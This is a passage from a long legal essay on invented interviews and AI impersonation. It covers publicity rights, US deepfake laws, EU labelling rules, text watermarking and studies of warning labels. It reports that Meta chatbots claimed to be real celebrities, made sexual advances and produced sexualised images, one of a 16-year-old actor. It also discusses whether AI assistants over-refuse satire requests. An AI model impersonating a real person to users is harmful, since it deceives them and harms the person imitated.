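The material-change test suits an assistant that tidies up an interview transcript, because the result can be compared with the original. It is of little use when the assistant invents the whole interview, because all of the text is then a change. The dispute is then about whether readers believed the interview and whether it hurt the person.

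### Eastwood: a friendly interview that did damage

On 21 December 1993, the National Enquirer announced an "Exclusive Interview" with Clint Eastwood on its front page. The article quoted him talking affectionately about his girlfriend and about getting up at night with their new baby. Eastwood had never spoken to the paper and said the interview was fabricated. He sued for false endorsement under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, and for invasion of privacy and misuse of his name under California law. Although he did not sue for libel, he still had to prove actual malice because the defendant was a news publisher.

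A freelance writer, Cameron Docherty, had sold the interview to a British tabloid before the Enquirer bought it. He told the Enquirer's editor that he had taped Eastwood and then erased the tapes. The editor did not ask when or where Docherty had met Eastwood. He called the British paper, where a woman named Sharon, whose surname he never learned, vouched for Docherty. The least flattering fact in the piece was that Eastwood sometimes drank Scotch. The Enquirer's outside lawyer approved it largely because it was so sympathetic that Eastwood seemed unlikely to sue.

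The jury awarded Eastwood 150,000 dollars, half for damage to his reputation and half for the profit the Enquirer had made. The trial judge added 653,156 dollars in attorney's fees. On appeal, the judges had to decide for themselves whether the evidence of actual malice was strong enough. Kozinski (1997) wrote for a federal appeals court in *Eastwood v. National Enquirer, Inc* that the paper had more likely than not avoided finding out whether the interview was real, but that this did not meet the higher standard of proof. Two other papers had run similar material without any apparent complaint from Eastwood, and most of it fitted what the editor already knew about him.

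Eastwood won on a different falsehood, the impression that he had willingly talked to the Enquirer. The paper created it by printing "exclusive" three times, putting its own assistant editor's name on the piece, and adding touches such as "said with a chuckle". The editors knew that Eastwood had given them no interview, so they acted with actual malice even if Docherty's conversation with him had been genuine. Kozinski also took into account people who only glance at headlines in the supermarket queue, much as the German judges in the Caroline case had considered news-stand readers.

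The article was kind to Eastwood, but Kozinski reasoned that it could still hurt him. His fans might think he was a hypocrite, because he had worked hard to keep his private life private, or that his career was over if he was courting a tabloid. The damage came from the suggestion that he had agreed to talk, and it would have been the same whatever the article quoted him as saying.

An American lawyer for Michael Schumacher could use this argument against Die Aktuelle. Readers who believed the cover might have concluded that his private family had finally sold the story, and the editors knew there had been no interview. Schumacher might also have a false-light claim, since the answers were so intimate. But a jury would have to accept that he had suffered a real injury, so his case would be less certain than in Germany, where the claim rests mainly on the false attribution itself.

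### Falwell: the parody interview

In November 1983, Hustler, a pornographic magazine, printed a fake advertisement for Campari on its inside front cover. The real advertisements were interviews in which celebrities described their "first time", meaning their first taste of the drink. In Hustler's version, the television preacher Jerry Falwell recalled a drunken encounter with his mother in an outhouse. Hustler labelled the page a parody, "not to be taken seriously", in small print at the bottom.

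Falwell sued for libel and for intentional infliction of emotional distress, a tort that covers outrageous conduct meant to hurt. The jury rejected the libel claim because nobody could reasonably have understood the parody as describing actual facts. It still awarded him $100,000 for his distress, plus punitive damages.

In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), all eight participating justices of the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the magazine. They called the parody a poor relation of the political cartoon but doubted that any principle could separate the two. The nineteenth-century cartoonist Thomas Nast also meant to wound the politicians he drew, and an "outrageousness" standard would let jurors punish whatever offended their taste. The court held that public figures cannot recover damages for emotional distress caused by a publication unless it contains a false statement of fact made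 with actual malice. A year earlier, the German judges in the Strauß case had decided against the caricaturist.

Falwell's case is the strongest authority for a user who wants a first-person satire of a politician, since the parody was an invented interview and far crueller than most. The ruling depends on the jury's finding that nobody would believe the parody. The small print may have helped, but the content was so absurd that readers hardly needed it. A calm, plausible interview in which Falwell expressed doubts about his faith would have been much riskier to print, though far less offensive.

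### Courts and the laws against election deepfakes

AI has made convincing imitations easy to produce, and some states have responded with laws that go beyond defamation. California's came out of a dispute over a parody. In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris. It used an AI copy of her voice to make her call herself "a deep state puppet" and claim to hide her "total incompetence". Kohls labelled the video "parody" in its title. Elon Musk reposted it to a huge audience, and Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that it "should be illegal".

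In September Newsom signed two laws on deceptive election content. AB 2839 allowed people to sue over it, and AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label it after users reported it. Both covered only audio and visual media, so a written interview would fall outside them, but the reasons for striking them down are still relevant to text.

Kohls sued the day Newsom signed AB 2839. About two weeks later, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked the law (*Kohls v. Bonta*, 2024), and in 2025 Judge Mendez held it unconstitutional and permanently blocked it (*Kohls v. Bonta*, 2025). The judge accepted that California has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, for example, voters had received calls imitating Joe Biden's voice that told them not to vote. But a law that restricts political speech must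 use the least restrictive means available, and AB 2839 did not.

California had argued that AB 2839 resembled defamation law, and the judge spent much of the ruling explaining why it did not. A defamation claimant has to show harm to her own reputation. AB 2839 required only that a video be "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's electoral prospects, and it let anyone who received the video sue. The law also covered only unflattering fakes, so a video that made a candidate look wiser than she is was legal. The judge considered this viewpoint discrimination. A legislature could fix that by also banning flattering fakes, but that would restrict even more speech.

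AB 2839 exempted parody that carried a notice, but the required type was so large that the notice would have filled the screen on many videos. Judge Mendez held that this "would kill the joke". He pointed to other remedies, including defamation and privacy suits, fact-checking, and a narrower ban on falsehoods about when and where to vote. This reasoning is weakest on speed, because a lawsuit or a correction may come after the election. California's expert had warned that deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counter, but Mendez found that the state had not shown the alternatives would fail.

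The same judge had struck down AB 2655 earlier that month, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported. That ruling relied on Section 230, the federal law that generally prevents states from treating platforms as the publishers of their users' posts.

California appealed on 19 September 2025, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page that Kohls's lawyers maintain. The briefs filed in March 2026 concern AB 2655. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December. Elsewhere, Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* (September 2026) that Judge Susan Watters had ruled for a political committee accused of breaking a new election law on deepfakes. Trial courts' rulings do not bind judges in other states, so better-drafted laws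 may still survive.

### The free-speech case for writing what users ask

The First Amendment restrains governments, so these decisions leave private AI companies free to refuse any request. But many of the arguments against a broad legal ban also apply to an assistant that refuses whenever a user names a real person.

One argument against refusing is that a draft has not yet deceived anybody. Whether it does depends on where the user publishes it and how he presents it, and the assistant seldom has that information. Refusing therefore blocks many harmless uses to prevent a few harmful ones. Courts can instead hold whoever publishes the words liable after publication.

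AI assistants are also likely to refuse too often. When California was considering AB 2655, the American Civil Liberties Union and industry groups warned that platforms would block too much because no technology can reliably identify deceptive content, according to Alliance Defending Freedom (2026), a legal group representing some of the challengers. AI companies have a similar incentive to be overcautious, because a fake interview that goes viral brings bad publicity, while hardly anyone hears about a satire that an assistant declined to write. These refusals mostly affect people who, unlike professional comedians, cannot write the satire themselves.

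Writing in the first person also matters to satire. A monologue in which a politician cheerfully explains his own corruption is funnier, and often sharper criticism, than a paragraph describing it. An assistant that offers only the description has declined the request to speak as the politician.

These are good arguments for writing satire, but they depend on people being able to sort out the truth afterwards, which is often optimistic. Masson spent years in court and lost. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, once ran the headline "Ninth Circuit Court Overturns Death of Ruth Bader Ginsburg", and the fact-checking site Snopes consulted 15 sources before concluding that the story was baseless. Hurried readers will miss subtler jokes if professional fact-checkers can miss one this obvious.

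An assistant can reduce this risk by making every few sentences of the monologue too ridiculous to pass as a real quotation. *Falwell* suggests that absurdity protects the person better than small print does, and it is harder to remove than a notice because the user would have to rewrite the monologue to make it plausible. If the user then asks for something more believable, or wants it laid out as a news report, he may no longer want satire. The American view does not protect a realistic confession written to fool voters, so an assistant that follows this view should refuse to write one.

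### Kind words for someone who cannot answer

The view is weakest when the person is incapacitated and the words are pleasant. Suppose a local newspaper invents an interview in which a retired headteacher with advanced dementia thanks the staff of her care home and says how happy she is. Every reader believes it. Her reputation has not suffered, so she has no claim in defamation. In a state that recognises false light, a jury might find it highly offensive to attribute invented words to a woman who cannot object, or might find it harmless. Eastwood's argument would not help her, because she was not known for refusing interviews.

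Defenders can answer that the law should compensate injuries, and that there is nothing to compensate if readers think no less of her. A right against harmless words would also need someone to enforce it for her, probably a relative. That relative could then use it against a biographer, or a former pupil who writes a story about her, even though she might have enjoyed their work. If the words injure her in another way, for instance because someone uses them to get at her money, fraud law already applies. Her family can also tell the newspaper that she gave no interview.

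The worry about relatives is justified, but it applies mainly to fiction and criticism, which would remain lawful if the law banned only invented words that readers take as real. A correction from the headteacher's family is a poor substitute for her own, because her relatives may not know about the article or may have supplied the quotes themselves. *Gertz* made public figures prove more than private individuals partly because public figures can reply, but an incapacitated celebrity such as Schumacher is famous and cannot reply.

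Pleasant words can also hurt her without damaging her reputation. If the staff are neglecting her, an interview in which she praises them makes it less likely that anyone will check. Defamation law does not count this as an injury, because it protects what others think of her, not how they treat her. Nor does it cover the care-home question to the father with dementia, where the answer doesn't damage his reputation but may lead to him losing his home. Defenders of the American view would leave that problem to guardianship law.

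## The view that a person's identity must be licensed: publicity rights and replica laws

On this view, a person's name, voice and persona are worth money, the money belongs to him, and anyone who trades on them needs his permission. A company that puts a famous chef's name on a frying pan, for example, usually has to pay him. Suppose it sells a cooking app that answers questions as the chef, and says clearly that he had nothing to do with it. The app deceives nobody and the advice is good, so he has no case in defamation. But the view holds that the company has still wronged him, because he has lost a fee and can no longer promise a rival company that his name will appear only on its products.

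The usual argument for requiring a license is that people build their reputations through years of work, and others should not profit from them for free. One objection is that fame also depends on luck and on the public. In 1979, California's Supreme Court accepted that the public's reaction to a name "may be fortuitous", but it still thought the person should control the commercial opportunities that follow. People also use famous names freely in ordinary speech. A teacher who tells her class to write like Stephen King owes him nothing, so the right cannot cover every profitable mention of a name.

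### What the right of publicity covers

*Is This Real?* (2026), a guide to AI impersonation from the law firm Wiley, describes the right of publicity as protection against unauthorised commercial use of a person's name, likeness, voice or other identifying attributes. In the United States, the right is mostly a matter of state law, and the details vary.

Under California's judge-made right of publicity, a claimant must show that the defendant used her identity without her consent and to his own advantage, and that this injured her. Section 3344 of the California Civil Code also covers anyone who knowingly uses a person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products or to sell products. If the person is a child, a parent or guardian must consent. New York's statute requires written consent before anyone uses a living person's name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice for advertising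 or trade.

A claimant under these rules does not have to prove that a statement was false. To avoid conflict with the First Amendment, courts generally exempt news reporting and most art, but in New York a writer can lose that protection by inventing too much. In the 1960s the baseball pitcher Warren Spahn won damages and an injunction against an admiring children's biography in which the author had made up much of the dialogue. Later courts have read the ruling narrowly, but it still gives an American claimant something close to the German rule on invented interviews, at least where a publisher sells fiction as fact.

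### Transformative use

Someone who turns a celebrity's identity into something new can rely on a defence called transformative use, which the California Supreme Court set out in 2001. An artist had drawn the Three Stooges, a comedy trio, in charcoal and sold the portraits on T-shirts. The court asked whether the celebrities' likeness was raw material for an original work or the whole of what he was selling. The drawings were skilful, but people bought them because they showed the Stooges, so the artist lost.

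Two years later, the same court ruled for a comic book that turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into half-human worms. In 2011 a California appeals court rejected the defence for a video game in which realistic avatars of the band No Doubt performed rock songs, because the band had become famous by performing songs.

Realistic drama has more freedom than these cases suggest. In 2018, a California appeals court threw out Olivia de Havilland's suit over a television series in which an actress playing her gave an interview that never took place. The court held that film-makers don't need permission to portray real people, and that the people portrayed can't veto how they appear.

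Hustler's parody of Jerry Falwell would easily pass the transformative-use test. A chatbot that tries to answer exactly as a living novelist would is much closer to the No Doubt avatars, and its defence weakens as the imitation improves. Developers therefore face a trade-off, because a more faithful imitation is also less likely to mislead users about what the novelist thinks.

### Meta's celebrity chatbots

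In August 2025, the news agency Reuters found chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp that imitated Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez without their permission. Users had built many of the bots with a Meta tool, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two of Swift.

Reuters' *Meta's flirty celebrity chatbots spark outrage and legal questions* (2025) reports that, during weeks of testing, the bots insisted they were the real stars, made sexual advances and suggested meeting in person. When the testers asked for intimate photos, bots of adult celebrities produced realistic pictures of those celebrities in lingerie or in the bath. A bot imitating Walker Scobell, a 16-year-old actor, produced a shirtless picture of him at the beach.

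Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the company's policies were meant to prohibit such images and blamed poor enforcement. Meta deleted about a dozen of the bots, some of them labelled as parodies. It described the employee's bots as product tests, although users had interacted with them more than ten million times.

Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that California's publicity law probably covered the bots. He doubted that they were transformative, because they reproduced the star without creating anything new. Calling such a bot a parody would hardly make it transformative if it does not make fun of anyone.

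Lost fees are only a small part of what was wrong here. California's parental-consent rule formally protects Scobell, but a missed modelling fee is a poor measure of the harm a sexualised picture does to a boy of 16. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, was more worried that obsessive fans or stalkers would form attachments to the bots. A licence would not protect an actress from that, though she could consider the risk before signing one.

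### Grammarly's unwitting experts

A dispute that began in 2026 concerns text alone, whereas Meta's bots also produced pictures. The dispute is over Expert Review, a tool that the writing assistant Grammarly launched in August 2025 for customers who paid 12 dollars a month. The tool analyzed a customer's draft and displayed a message that it was "applying ideas from" someone such as Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist. It then placed short comments, such as "Sharpen the opening", beside the text under her name. Customers who clicked on a comment got longer advice "inspired" by her.

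The supposed experts, some of them dead, included Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and obscure academics, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*. Angwin found out from an article by Casey Newton, another journalist whose name Grammarly had used. The chief executive of Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, then announced that the company would disable the tool and "reimagine" it to give the experts more control, according to the claims site Claim Depot.

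Angwin sued on 11 March 2026 on behalf of herself and hundreds of others. Her lawyers, Romer-Friedman and Berman, rely on the California and New York publicity laws in their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) and ask for the profits Superhuman made from the names. They add that Angwin might disagree with the advice, and that a student who followed it and got a bad grade might blame her.

The comments were short instructions without an "I", so they are a borderline case of voicing, but they fit the licensing view very well. A defamation claim would almost certainly fail, because "Sharpen the opening" is sensible advice that embarrasses nobody.

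Superhuman could argue that "inspired by" was accurate, because the tool drew on published work and nobody owns ideas about how to write. Anyone may study Angwin's articles and teach her methods, and crediting her is normal. But Grammarly could have sold the same comments without any names. It presumably added them because customers would trust or enjoy the advice more, and the right of publicity protects that added value. The provider of a general-purpose assistant that comments as King at a user's request would probably face less legal risk, since it did not pick his name to attract customers.

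### Two cloned voices

In the summer of 2025, a New York court considered whether a company needed permission to use a cloned voice, and a Berlin court considered the same question about a YouTuber. Their reasoning also helps show when the law covers written imitations.

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors, say that the start-up Lovo hired them through the freelance site Fiverr without identifying itself. It paid Lehrman $1,200 for recordings it promised to use only for research, and Sage $400 for what it described as test scripts for radio advertisements that nobody outside the company would hear. They later heard a podcast whose narrator sounded just like Lehrman. Lovo was selling a clone of his voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and a clone of hers as "Sally Coleman".

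In *Opinion and Order*, Oetken (2025) had to assume these allegations were true because Lovo had asked him to dismiss the case before trial. He dismissed most of the federal claims. Copyright protects a particular recording but does not stop anyone from imitating its sound. He allowed the claims under New York's publicity statute to continue. Lovo argued that because the legislature had added a rule on digital replicas of dead people in 2021, the older sections must exclude replicas of the living. Oetken replied that New York's highest court had already applied those sections to computer-generated images, so the legislature did not need to mention living people again.

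The invented names did not help Lovo either, because the statute protects the voice as well as the name. Written imitations are different because people can recognise a voice under any name, but few would recognise a writer from a page of advice. Oetken noted that New York courts have consistently dismissed claims over fictional characters who only share a real person's traits under another name. If Grammarly had built an adviser called "Jane" entirely from Angwin's articles, she would probably have had no claim in New York.

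The actors may never get a final ruling. Lovo filed for bankruptcy, and Oetken paused the case in May 2026, before a hearing on another motion to dismiss. The company estimated its assets at about $245,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026).

The Berlin claimant was Manfred Lehmann, the German voice of Bruce Willis. A YouTuber with 190,000 subscribers had used an AI voice that sounded like Lehmann's in two videos mocking the government. Both videos ended with a referral to the YouTuber's online shop, which sold T-shirts with slogans such as "woke zero". The YouTuber replied that he had bought the voice from an AI company and that the videos were satire.

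LG Berlin II (2025), a regional court, awarded Lehmann 4,000 euros plus legal costs. It held that an AI imitation interferes with the personality right just as a human impersonation does. The court rejected the satire defence because the videos mocked the government rather than Lehmann, and used his voice only to attract viewers and customers. The YouTuber could have made the same jokes in another voice. His payment to the AI company did not matter because he had not shown that Lehmann had agreed to let the company clone his voice and pass it on.

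The judges relied partly on commercial use, but they considered it decisive that listeners might think Lehmann had agreed to voice the videos, as some commenters had named him. They also objected that the videos carried no notice about AI. A clear notice might therefore have changed the result in Berlin, but it would have made little difference in New York, because a claimant under the publicity statute does not have to prove confusion.

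### What the new replica laws leave out

Legislators have also written rules for digital replicas, which are computer-made imitations of a real person's voice or appearance. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 added voices to the state's existing protection of names, photographs and likenesses. It also lets people sue those who distribute software made mainly to imitate someone's voice or likeness without permission. California passed two replica laws that year. One restricts contracts that let a replica replace a performer's own work, and the other protects dead celebrities.

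U.S. Congress' *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) is a bill that would give everyone in the United States a right in their voice and visual likeness, limited to a "highly realistic electronic representation" of either. The Danish government proposed a similar right in 2025 as an amendment to copyright law, with exceptions for satire and parody. It planned for the amendment to take effect on 31 March 2026.

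| Law or proposal | Whom it protects | Does it reach plain text? |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee: ELVIS Act | Everyone | Only if someone uses a name to advertise or sell |
| California: section 3344 | Living people | Only if someone uses a name on a product or to sell one |
| California: 2024 replica laws | Performers under contract; dead celebrities | No, only voice and appearance |
| New York: sections 50 and 51 | Living people | Only if someone uses a name for advertising or trade |
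| New York: 2021 replica rule | Dead performers | No, only voice and appearance |
| United States: NO FAKES bill | Everyone | No, only voice and appearance |
| Denmark: 2025 proposal | Everyone | No, only physical traits such as voice and appearance |

These new rules are aimed at fakes such as a cloned-voice recording of Die Aktuelle's Schumacher interview, but none of them would have covered the interview as printed. Legislators had reasons for the difference. A recording convinces people by itself, while readers believe a printed quotation largely because they trust the publisher. A replica right in written words would also cover novels, plays and many jokes. But a chatbot can hold a plausible conversation for hours, and a user who has talked to "Taylor Swift" for that long may be as convinced as someone who has heard ten seconds of her voice.

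The NO FAKES bill has run into free-speech objections even though it does not cover text. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, as Holland & Knight (2026) reported. On 30 September, its sponsor Marsha Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Ted Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, objected. He was concerned that it could cover satire from sites such as The Onion and the AI videos that President Trump shares, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). If the Senate and the House do not both pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

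### People whose names are worth nothing

The right of publicity covers ordinary people as well as celebrities. New York passed its statute after a flour company printed the face of an unknown teenager, Abigail Roberson, on thousands of posters and the state's highest court rejected her claim in 1902. Angwin's lawyers likewise argue that companies may not use anyone's identity without permission, whether or not the person is famous.

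Famous people still benefit much more from these laws, because compensation usually depends on the market price. The Berlin court based Lehmann's award on the fee that reasonable parties would have agreed. A witness who had arranged work for him for years testified that he was the most-booked advertising voice in Germany, with fees for video advertising starting at about 1,800 euros, and the court settled on 2,000 per video. Under the same test, the retired headteacher with dementia might receive close to nothing. California sets a minimum award of 750 dollars for such cases, which would not pay for much of a lawyer's time. A class action like Angwin's can combine hundreds of small claims, but a single patient in a care home would have no other claimants to join.

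The headteacher would have a decent claim if the care home printed her invented praise in its brochure, because that is advertising. She would have a weaker claim against a local newspaper, which could argue that it was reporting news, although Spahn's case might help her in New York. When the son asks an assistant whether his father wants to move to a home, the father would have no claim, because the son isn't selling anything. A rule based on trade therefore doesn't cover the request with the most serious consequences for the person imitated.

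Treating identity as property also means that it can be sold, and somebody else would have to sell it for an incapacitated person. If the wrong in the Schumacher interview was unpaid use of his name, Funke could have avoided it by paying the family beforehand. Few of the people who found the interview degrading would have thought better of it if the family had been paid. The NO FAKES bill addresses part of this danger. Licences would have to be in writing, describe the intended uses and last no more than ten years while the person is alive, according to the Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*. These limits help an actor who can read the contract more than someone who no longer can.

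Following the Bundesgerichtshof, LG Berlin II held that the fee is due whether or not the person would or could have granted a licence, because the payment compensates for the loss of control and does not imply that the person agreed. An incapacitated person's claim would therefore not fail merely because he could not have signed a licence. However, he would receive only the market price, even though he may never have wanted to sell.

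## The view that a clear label is enough: EU disclosure rules and tests of labels

A label costs much less than a licence and requires no negotiation. Readers learn nothing false about an athlete if a magazine prints an invented interview with him under the heading "A machine wrote these answers. The athlete took no part." People who think a clear label is enough conclude that the magazine owes him nothing more. Writers can publish satire, fiction and experiments without asking permission, and readers can tell what each text is.

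Labelling has practical advantages over the other remedies. A consent rule prevents some texts altogether, a defamation suit comes long after publication, and a licence fee mostly helps people whose names sell. A label takes effect before a reader can be misled, and it helps a retired headteacher as much as a film star. But it works only if readers notice it, understand it and then stop treating the words as evidence about the person. Lawmakers can make a label conspicuous and plain, but psychologists have to test whether people then disregard the words.

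European Union law comes closest to this view. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, requires only disclosure and forbids no content. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that its purpose is to reduce impersonation, deception, manipulation and fraud. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

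### What Article 50 requires

The article divides its duties between providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which are the businesses, public bodies and professionals that use them.

Under EU rules, a provider whose system talks to people must make sure they know it is a machine, unless this is obvious. The Commission wants the notice to appear by the start of a session. Meta's celebrity bots would need such a notice, but it would do little good if a bot then insisted it was the real star, as Meta's did.

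Providers must also mark the text, images, audio and video that their systems produce, so that software can recognise them as machine-made. Spelling corrections and translations are exempt because they do not change the meaning. The guidelines also exempt assistive technology that only turns a disabled person's own input into words or speech. This distinction is sensible for people who have lost their speech. A patient who picks words on a device is still their author, whereas an assistant that composes answers from his old interviews is not conveying anything he meant to say.

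The Act requires deployers to disclose deep fakes, which it defines as images, audio or video that AI has made or altered, that resemble existing people, things, places or events, and that someone could mistake for genuine. The definition leaves out text, so it covers a recording of invented words in a podcast guest's cloned voice but not a transcript of them. If a deep fake is evidently satirical or fictional, the disclosure must not spoil the work and can go in the credits or accompanying notes. This partly answers Judge Mendez's objection that California's oversized notice would ruin the joke.

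Under a separate rule, a deployer that publishes text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose if a machine generated or altered it. This duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. In the European Commission's *Article 50*, the lighter treatment of satire is part of the rule on deep fakes, so a machine-written political monologue that nobody reviewed may need a plainer label than a satirical video.

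Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the Act this year, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. Deployers got no extra time for visible labels. They don't have to label texts they published before August, but must label older texts they publish for the first time now. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. Anyone can complain to the authorities, but a fine does not compensate the person impersonated.

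### Would an invented magazine interview need a label?

Suppose a German magazine now publishes an AI-written interview with a racing driver who can no longer speak. The magazine is a deployer because it uses the AI system professionally. A fan who posts the same interview on social media is not a deployer, because the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* treats such posts as personal activity unless the person regularly makes money from them. The fan can therefore leave the label off, however many people read the post.

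The rule on deep fakes does not apply to printed answers. If the magazine added a realistic generated photograph of the driver in conversation, the rule would require it to label the picture but not the words beside it.

The magazine has published the text, since a large and indefinite group of people can read it. A chatbot answer seen only by its user would not count as published, nor would a company's internal newsletter. Unlike a fantasy novel, the interview is also meant to inform, which the Commission takes to mean communicating knowledge, opinions or facts.

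It is much less clear that the interview concerns a matter of public interest. The Commission lists politics, justice, public health, consumer safety and several other fields, along with cultural developments that may be a subject of public debate. An invented interview in which a minister announces a tax rise would obviously qualify. One about the driver's coma and marriage may not, and the magazine's publisher could argue that it doesn't. The interview would then need no label because it is about his private life, which is also why it infringes his personality right so seriously.

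Even if the interview concerned a matter of public interest, the magazine could try to use the exception for edited text. An editor read the interview before publication, and the publisher is legally responsible for it. The rule requires only "a process of human review or editorial control", and on its face this seems enough.

The Commission reads the exception more strictly. A reviewer must examine the substance and at least check the facts, so a spelling check or a quick approval does not count. A fact-checker would find that the driver did not say these things, so on that reading a knowingly invented interview can never pass review. A publisher might answer that its editors had checked an openly fictional piece by the standards that apply to fiction. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives this argument some support by letting media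 companies rely on their existing editorial procedures. The stricter reading seems to me to fit the rule's purpose better, but no court has settled the question.

The exception also trusts the editor to protect the reader, and at Die Aktuelle the editors had designed the misleading cover themselves.

Under the code of practice, a compulsory label should be an icon or notice with the letters "AI" at the top of the text or near its headline. An admission in the last third of the article, like Die Aktuelle's, would not meet this standard. But readers could not tell from the icon that the driver said nothing. One official version reads "AI generated" and another "AI modified", and a reader could easily suppose that software had shortened or tidied up a real conversation. The code states that the disclosure concerns artificial origin, not whether the content is trustworthy. It also does not cover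 material invented by people, so the freelancer who made up Soraya's interview would have needed no label.

The same steps give these results for other requests:

| Text | Visible label under Article 50? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A rehearsal with an imitation of the boss | No | Only the user reads it |
| A satirical monologue by a head of government | Probably, if a professional publishes it without real human review | It conveys opinions about politics |
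| An interview with an incapacitated athlete | Unclear | His health may not be a matter of public interest, and the publisher may claim the editing exception |
| An "answer" from a father with dementia | No | The family keeps it private |
| Writing advice under professors' names | Probably not | Each customer sees only the comments on their own draft |
| A director's quote in a press release | No, if the director checks the substance | The company has reviewed it and takes responsibility |

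### How providers watermark text

Independent experts drafted the code of practice, and the European Commission published it in June 2026. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must prove that their own methods are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral among those that accepted the rules for providers.

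Plain text, unlike images and PDFs, cannot carry a signed note about its origin in file metadata, so the EU's AI transparency code relies on a watermark hidden in the text itself, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). The code exempts texts under 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models work with), or about 150 English words.

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word from several plausible ones. A common type of watermark uses a secret key to favour some of these candidates, in a pattern that changes with the preceding words. Readers don't notice the pattern, but software with the key can count how often the favoured words turn up.

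Suppose the key favours half of the candidate words, and the watermark raises their share of the text from 50 to 60 per cent. In an interview of 1,000 words, a human writer would use about 500 favoured words, give or take 16, so a count of 600 is almost certainly not due to chance. In a quotation of 50 words, the watermark produces about 30 favoured words where a human would average 25, and roughly one human text in ten reaches 30 by chance. Watermarks therefore work badly on short texts. The invented sentence attributed to Renate Künast that circulated on Facebook would be far too short to carry one.

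In August 2026 Anthropic began marking Claude's output worldwide, not just in Europe, according to *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026). Google has its own watermark, SynthID, whose partners include OpenAI, Apple and NVIDIA, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that some users feared favouring certain words to mark text would make the writing worse, a claim that experts reject.

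Critics complain more about who can read the marks. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist formerly of OpenAI, was "gratified" that the law passed but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools. For now, the code lets providers restrict text detectors to verified experts, including journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, because the results can mislead. This caution is reasonable because an unreliable public detector would lead people to accuse innocent writers. But someone at a news-stand still can't check whether an interview is marked. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls the result "Machine-Only Transparency", because a friend who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark.

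PPC Land reports that Meta signed the code but warned that a growing array of labels could end up "overwhelming people". Labels may also make unlabelled text, including interviews that a human invented, look more trustworthy than it is.

Even a perfect watermark detector would show only that a machine wrote a quotation, not whether the person quoted had adopted the words, which is what readers need to know. A speech that an assistant drafted and a minister approved contains the same watermark as a forged confession.

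### Do people disregard words they know are fake?

The psychologists Clark and Lewandowsky tested whether a clear label is enough in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*. They showed people deepfake videos in which someone admitted to a crime or a moral lapse, and used explicit warnings that the footage was not real. *Seeing is Believing*, an earlier version of the paper, describes the video from the first two experiments. John Carter, a fictional local politician, talks quietly for one minute in a noisy bar with a glass of wine in his hand. The clip starts and stops abruptly, as if cut from a longer recording.

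The three experiments had 175, 275 and 223 participants, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the research. Many participants still relied on the video when they judged whether the person was guilty, despite the warning. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect and know it from older research on news stories that were later corrected.

This is a serious problem for the label view, but warnings are not useless, because a warning could remove most of a video's influence even if some remains. The participants knew nothing else about Carter. They learned from the warning that the confession was fake, but not that he was innocent, and some may have thought that nobody would fake a confession by a blameless man. People who watch a fake clip of a real politician have years of other information to weigh against it.

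A study in *Communication Research* supports the same conclusion. Deepfake videos reduced support for the politicians they targeted even when viewers suspected a fake, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage, according to Petrova (2026) in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. This evidence is less direct, though, because suspecting a fake is weaker than reading a clear label.

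Both studies used video, and people might find print easier to discount. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested this with 443 participants, who saw, heard or read invented political scandals. The homemade deepfakes planted false memories and in some cases cut the reported intention to vote for a politician by up to 20 per cent, but they were not consistently more effective than simple text. If that holds more widely, the AI Act's stricter treatment of video reflects little difference in how strongly the media influence people.

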